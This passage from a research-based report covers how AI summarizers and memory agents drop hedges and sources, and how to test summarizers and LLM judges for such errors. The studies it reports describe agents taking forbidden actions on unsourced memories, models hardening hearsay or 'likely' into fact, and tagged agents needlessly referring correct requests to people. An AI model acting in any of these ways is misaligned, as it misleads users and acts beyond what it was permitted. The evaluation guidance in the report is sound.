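A doctor on the research team reviewed 24 pairs and judged 14 of the additions to be genuine overcalls, open possibilities that the record did not support. Most of the other ten were reasonable given the record, so the headline rates partly count models repeating sensible ideas. Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls spread, and the doctor thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Seven out of 14 isn't a typical rate, because the researchers chose equal numbers of pairs with and without spread.

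The rates also depend on how much the first model wrote. When a different model added the diagnoses, it used about six words instead of 16, and Gemma repeated them roughly half as often.

### When hedges vanish and when they persist

mem0 turned a rumor about Alice into a fact, while the hospital summaries kept nearly every "possible". The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues told the summarizing model to hedge each finding exactly as the notes did. The default memory prompt in one of Kwon's tests asked for short, standalone facts that a later agent could rely on, which almost invites the model to drop a "probably". A hospital summary also has room for several hundred words, whereas a stored memory is often one sentence. Nobody has varied the instructions and the length separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

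Keeping a hedge is clearly better than dropping it, but the claim can still spread. A doctor who reads "possible blood clot" may order a scan for a clot that no clinician suspected. This could happen outside an experiment, because some commercial AI scribes have suggested diagnoses the clinician didn't make.

Comparing the summary with the record won't catch the error, because the summary is faithful to the note. Someone has to compare the original note with the visit, preferably before other notes repeat the error. Liu and colleagues tested only one round of summarizing, but repeated paraphrasing can gradually remove the hedge and turn a possibility into a finding.

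### Keeping the tentative wording

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that writes the memory to keep hedges and sources. In Kwon's test of this instruction, wrong approvals based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. The agent referred 70% of those requests to a person, up from 35%, but still acted normally on facts that someone had stated with confidence. The test was small, and the model still dropped some hedges.

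Zhan and colleagues found a similar benefit on a larger scale. When they required models to store the outside claims, the models upgraded 55.8% of them. The rate fell to 9.9% when they told the models to preserve who made each claim, any uncertainty, and whether the user had agreed.

The agent then has to pay attention to what is in its memory. In another of their tests, agents took a forbidden action in 50.3% of cases when the stored claim had lost its source, and still did so in 40.5% when the stored text included the source.

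### Adding an "unverified" tag

Another option is to leave the stored claim unchanged and mark it as unverified. Kwon tested this separately with false and correct memories. A referral is needless here if a request is passed to a person even though the stored role was correct.

| Model | Wrong approvals, no tag | Wrong approvals, tag | Needless referrals, tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
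| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The tag helped with the two Claude models, but it also led them to treat many correct memories as doubtful. It did little or nothing for the other three models. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped every wrong approval, but only because the agents referred every request to a person, including those where the memory was right.

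Kwon concludes that agents ignore a tag placed beside a confident claim. But in the earlier comparison of wordings, the phrase "recorded but never verified" stopped almost all wrong approvals on the same five models. Kwon's result may therefore depend on the exact wording of the tag or on the rest of the prompt.

Labels did much better in the tests by Zhan and colleagues. Their labels stated what a memory could be used for, such as whether it could justify an action without the user's approval. Such a label largely settles what the agent should do about a doubtful memory, which the label "unverified" leaves the agent to decide. With correct labels, forbidden actions fell from 50.3% to 5.8%. In a complete system where a model assigned the labels, forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

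### Checking a second source

Kwon also gave three models access to a staff directory that listed Alice's real role. All three then decided every request correctly, without referring any to a person. The directory was always right by design, so the test shows only that agents follow a reliable official record over an old memory. If nobody updated the directory, the agents would presumably make mistakes again.

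Storing the correction next to the old fact is less reliable than a directory. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four stored statements and told them that newer statements replaced older ones. Two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B, answered all 74 questions correctly when the outdated statement was absent. When it was swapped in for an unrelated statement, Qwen2.5 7B answered 44.6% correctly and Qwen3 14B answered 87.8%, although the correction was still there.

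The test was unusually hard in one respect because the "corrections" were often false. One replaced Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, so a model's own knowledge favored the old answer. Real updates may cause less confusion.

A memory system can avoid the conflict by retiring old facts as new ones arrive. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier fact no longer holds. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing systems tested, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly when given the conversation history. GPT-4o mini got 8.7% by itself and 8.3% with the memory system mem0.

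The researchers' own system checks each new remark against the stored facts and marks the outdated ones as stale. It raised GPT-4o mini's score to 68.0%, but only to between 32% and 43% on everyday requests that didn't mention the change. Such a system would still have missed the change in Alice's role, because no later remark in the agent's memory indicated it. To catch a change like that, the agent has to look up the current role before it acts.

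## How to test a summarizer for these errors

Published error rates seldom separate status and attribution errors from other mistakes, so anyone choosing a summarizer may have to run their own test. A small test needs a few dozen documents and at least two people to label them. An LLM judge can extend the test to thousands of summaries, but the results need correcting for the judge's mistakes.

### A test by hand

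The test works like the label-and-compare check for medical records, but it covers any kind of statement. Each statement gets three labels:

| Label | Options | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time | past, current, planned, unclear | Judge from the date of the source, not from today |
| Firmness | confirmed, possible, proposed, denied | A suggestion stays "proposed" until somebody accepts it |
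| Holder | a named person, the group, nobody | Use "the group" only if more than one person expressed the view |

The procedure has six steps:

1. Pick sources like those the tool will handle, including some with hedges, corrections and disagreements.
2. Label the important statements in each source before anyone sees a summary. A person who has just read "It will move to Contoso" may hear Ben's "might" as firmer than it was.
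3. Run the tool with its everyday settings, and split each summary into statements. Keep phrases such as "until March" attached to the statement they limit.
4. Match each summary statement to the passage behind it, and to any later passage that changes it.
5. Have someone who hasn't seen the source or its labels apply the same three labels to the summary statements.
6. Compare the two sets of labels, and record the type, direction and severity of every difference.

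Two people should label each text separately, and a third can settle their disagreements. People often disagree about small differences in certainty, so four levels of certainty are probably enough.

Some summary statements won't match any passage, and some of these will be fabrications. Kwon's checking tool, FACTWASH, reports unmatched statements as "uncheckable" instead of passing them, and a test by hand should also count them separately.

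Labeling every statement takes longer than giving each summary one verdict, but it is worth doing. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that people's labels for whole summaries don't reliably reflect errors in individual sentences.

Three severity levels are enough: the error changes nothing a reader would do, it wastes someone's time, or it could lead to a harmful decision. The error rate also depends on which statements are counted. Suppose the summaries contain 400 statements, 60 of them based on hedged passages, and the tool has dropped 12 of those hedges. The error rate is 3% of all statements but 20% of those based on hedged passages, and the second figure is a better guide to how the tool would handle a tentative discussion. Even if a test of 300 statements finds no errors, the true rate could be about 1%.

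### Matched pairs

A matched-pair test evaluates a checker, not a summarizer. The tester changes one thing in a correct summary and runs the checker on both versions.

| Change | Correct version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | Northwind was the supplier. | Northwind is the supplier. |
| Hedge | Ben said that if the audit went badly, they might move to Contoso. | Ben said that if the audit went badly, they would move to Contoso. |
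| Name | Chloe thinks the cost estimate is too low. | Ben thinks the cost estimate is too low. |
| None (control) | Chloe thinks the cost estimate is too low. | Chloe considers the cost estimate too low. |

For each of the first three pairs, the checker gets credit only if it passes the correct version and rejects the altered one. A checker that rejects everything catches every error but scores zero, and one that answers at random gets about 25% of the pairs right. The control pairs, where both versions are correct, show whether the checker rejects harmless rewording.

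Each pair differs in only one respect, so a failure points to one weakness. A checker that gets 95% of the name pairs right and 40% of the hedge pairs can help find misattributed remarks, but it can't confirm that a summary kept the source's hedges.

### Injecting errors from a list

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model insert the errors. They use inserted errors rather than real ones because, according to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models, and are expensive to label.

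*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for testing a summarizer systematically. Its texts are reviews of scientific papers, which make claims about a paper much as a summary does. It starts with nine broad types of error. "Temporal" covers wrong tenses, wrong times and changes such as "might" to "will", and "Attribution Failure" covers claims credited to the wrong source or stated as fact without a source.

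Language models divided the nine error types into 205 specific ones, each with an instruction for producing it, and experts reviewed the overlaps. For each sentence in a real review, a model then identified which types could plausibly occur there (a wrong number, for example, can only occur in a sentence that has a number) and rewrote the sentence to include one of them. A final check discarded any rewrite that still meant the same as the original.

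Lin and colleagues then gave models the altered sentences and asked which of the nine types each contained. The table shows F1 scores for papers from the 2024 NeurIPS conference.

| Type | GPT-5.2, prompted | Qwen3-32B, trained on injected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Temporal | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Attribution failure | 0.19 | 0.64 |

A model can flag a sentence as wrong but mislabel the type of error, so these scores don't show how many errors each model would miss. They do suggest that a judge's labels are unreliable for counting errors by type, unless someone has trained the judge or checked the labels.

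A smaller test can use simpler instructions. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) prompts a model to find the main clause of a sentence, identify its parts and change only the specified part. A person should still read every pair, because a model told to change a tense may also change something else.

### Are injected errors easier to catch?

A checker that catches artificial errors can still fail on answers written by an AI. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested checkers that compare the overall meaning of two texts. When researchers created errors by swapping answers between unrelated questions, the checkers separated wrong answers from right ones with no false alarms. On answers written by ChatGPT, where the errors were mostly subtle rewordings or plausible inferences, the false-alarm rate was 100%.

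Changing "might" to "will" is much subtler than swapping answers, but Kwon found a large gap between written test cases and real output for lost hedges and sources too. As a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 92% of 26 bad memories in a set of deliberately unusual test cases, but only 30% of 20 in real output from a memory system. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50% of the real ones. The samples are small, but a developer who tested Haiku only on the written cases would have badly overestimated it.

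Natural errors aren't always harder to catch, though. Two experts read 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews for Lin and colleagues and found 20 with errors. Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, caught 17 of them and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the other reviews. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on injected errors caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so only 7% of its flags were right. In a test that injected errors into reviews from the same conference, 87% of its flags were right. Much of the difference is because about half the reviews in that test contained an error, compared with 1.7% of the real ones.

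A tester can also provoke errors rather than collect or invent them. Belikova and Rykov describe test sets in which models make their own mistakes under conditions chosen to cause them. For example, a tester could have a meeting tool summarize a discussion full of rejected proposals. The errors would then be the tool's own, and there should be enough of them to count.

### One question or several

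A tester can ask an LLM judge separate questions about certainty, time and source instead of asking whether a summary is faithful. For example, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a question about whether a summary claims that participants jointly reached an agreement that only one of them expressed. Another of its questions is whether the summary treats hypotheticals, jokes and reported remarks as such.

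Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*. Their judge scored each summary from 1 to 10 on 30 questions, about half of which concerned certainty, time or attribution. Either the judge or a small classifier trained on human-labelled English examples then turned the scores into one verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy against human verdicts, averaged over non-English languages, eight for news summaries and four for answers based on retrieved text. The OSS-120B averages are calculated from the published results for each language.

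| Judge | Method | News summaries | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | One general question | 70.1% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Separate questions, judge decides | 74.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | Separate questions, classifier decides | 74.9% | 81.6% |
| OSS-120B | One general question | 74.5% | 80.9% |
| OSS-120B | Separate questions, classifier decides | 74.8% | 81.2% |

Separate questions improved Qwen's agreement with people. Most of the gain on summaries came without the classifier, but nearly all of the gain on answers depended on it. With OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, there was almost no gain. Separate questions may mainly help judges that handle the general question badly.

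Sheth and colleagues also found that scoring each group of questions in its own call worked one to two points better than scoring them all together. But the human raters recorded only whether a text was faithful, so nobody has shown from these data that asking a judge about tense makes it agree with people about tense.

Results from other tasks are mixed. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) covers essay grading and instruction following. Simpler, separate criteria did not reliably make AI judges agree more with people. Examples and added context tended to help, but the effect varied by model. When the judges scored the organization of one set of essays, a revised prompt with examples raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human graders from 0.50 to 0.54 but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.55 to 0.53.

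A judge's accuracy also depends on which text it splits into claims. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judges that split an answer into claims with judges that assessed it whole. Splitting the answer worked as well or slightly better when the errors were contradictions, but was up to 15.5 points less accurate when they were omissions because, like FActScore, it checks only the claims in the answer. Splitting the reference text instead gave the best results on the dataset where that gap was largest.

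A dropped hedge or condition is a small omission, so a judge should probably start from the source. It could list every "might", "if" and "according to", then check whether each one survived where it was needed. Kwon's tool does something similar. A model reads one sentence at a time, marks whether it hedges or names a source, and quotes the words that show this. Ordinary code then compares the results for the two texts. The model found 79% of hedged sentences and 60% of attributed ones, while a word list found 62% and 45%.

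Anyone who writes separate questions should test them on statements that people have already labeled, because agreement between judges doesn't show that they agree with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer instructions made a panel of judges more consistent with one another but no closer to human graders.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The share of statements a judge flags is not the error rate, because some flags are false and some errors go unflagged. If people have labeled a sample, they can measure the judge's catch rate (the share of errors it flags) and its pass rate (the share of correct statements it accepts). All the flags come from these two groups:

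flag rate = catch rate × true rate + (1 − pass rate) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flag rate + pass rate − 1) ÷ (catch rate + pass rate − 1)

If a hypothetical judge catches 55% of errors, passes 95% of correct statements and flags 9% of all the statements it checks, the estimated error rate is (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.55 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.50, or 8%.

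The raw 9% is close to the true 8% only because the judge's missed errors and false flags nearly cancel out. In 1,000 statements there would be 80 errors, of which the judge catches 44 and misses 36. It also flags 46 of the 920 correct statements. Of its 90 flags, 46 are false, so a person who trusted every flag would be wrong about half the time.

The estimate also depends on which errors the judge was tested on. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong names but only 30% of strengthened hedges. A test set with equal numbers of each gives the 55% used above. If the real summaries contain a different mix, the same 9% means something else:

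| Errors in the real summaries | Catch rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong names | 80% | 5.3% |
| Half names, half hedges | 55% | 8.0% |
| One tenth names, nine tenths hedges | 35% | 13.3% |
| All strengthened hedges | 30% | 16.0% |

Such differences are realistic, since the judges Ramnath and colleagues tested did much better on some types of error than on others. The safest approach is to measure the catch rate and pass rate for each type and correct each count separately.

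False alarms matter even more when errors are rare. If the hypothetical judge's pass rate were 91% instead of 95%, false alarms alone could explain all its flags, and the estimate would fall to zero.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. (The paper counts correct answers as the positive cases, so its "sensitivity" is the pass rate here.) Measuring the invented judge on 100 errors and 100 correct statements, then running it on 1,000 new statements, would give a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 16%. With 1,000 correct statements in the labeled sample, the interval would narrow to between 4% and 13%. Labeling more correct statements is tedious, but here it narrows the interval more than finding more errors would. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample first to find out which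 kind is worth adding.

The correction can't make up for a very weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when the catch rate and pass rate add up to little more than 100%, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of automated transaction agents that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one test it flagged nothing, which gave almost no information about how many failures there were.

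The method also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new material as on the labeled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. The labeled sample had no pairs of comments by two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the judge was equally accurate on those pairs. A company that measures its judge on short team meetings and then applies it to board meetings makes the same assumption.

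### Summaries that link to their sources

Links from a summary to its source, like those in the heart-failure summarizer, can speed up human review. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) tested such links on summaries of news, cyberattack reports and posts about disasters. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one set of summaries from the full text. For another set, older software copied out the most important sentences, and GPT-3.5 only rewrote them as a paragraph. A program then linked each summary sentence to the three source sentences closest in meaning, and three people judged whether those source sentences supported or contradicted it.

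| Material | Contradictions, full text | Contradictions, rewritten extract |
|---|---|---|
| News | 13.3% | 5.6% |
| Cyberattacks, judged by general analysts | 14.4% | 7.8% |
| Cyberattacks, judged by security experts | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Disasters | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Rewritten extracts were easier to link. Their linked passages fully supported at least 74% of sentences in the news and cyberattack summaries, and 58.9% in the disaster summaries. Each set had only 30 sentences, and the judges differed greatly. On the cyberattack reports, one general analyst marked 16 contradictions, another three and the third none.

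Many of the contradictions came from faulty links rather than errors in the summaries. In the news and disaster material, a link often led to a sentence from another stage of the story, when the facts were different. A reader who followed it might change an accurate summary to match outdated information.

The study also found a real status error, in which GPT-3.5 changed a report's description of a network compromise from "likely" to "highly likely", although the prompt had told it not to deviate from the facts. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but links have this weakness whichever model writes the summary. Software that looks for the passage closest in meaning will link both "It will move to Contoso" and "It might move to Contoso" to Ben's remark, so the link shows only that somebody mentioned the move.

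The display should therefore show reviewers the matching sentence, who said it and when, the sentences around it, and any later passage on the same subject. Reviewers can then ask the same three questions about time, firmness and holder. This takes longer than checking that the topic matches, so it makes sense to start with statements about decisions, money, medication and deadlines.

### What a published error rate should state

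Anyone who publishes an error rate should give at least the following:

- **Source type:** what the tool summarized, in what language, and whether the errors were natural, provoked or injected.
- **Labels:** the definition of each error, and whether the rate is per statement, per summary or per hedged passage.
- **Agreement between graders:** a separate figure for each label, because people may agree about names and disagree about firmness.
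- **Model and date:** the exact version of the summarizer, its prompt and the month of the test.
- **Judge, if there was one:** its version, its catch and pass rates, the size of the labeled sample and a confidence interval.

Agreement between graders also affects how good a judge looks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) grouped test items by how much people agreed on them and found that comparisons between judges and people differed from group to group. On summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo fell significantly short of the human standard even on items where people largely agreed. An average over all items can hide this, so a report should show results separately for items where people largely agree.

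Most of this fits into a short paragraph, as in this invented example: "In November 2026, version 3.1 of the tool summarized 60 English-language staff meetings with its default prompt. Two people labeled all 1,200 statements, without an LLM judge. In 4% of statements the summary's wording was firmer than the speaker's, in 1% it presented a past fact as current, and in 2% it named the wrong person. Agreement between the labelers (kappa) was 0.61 for firmness, 0.84 for time and 0.93 for names."
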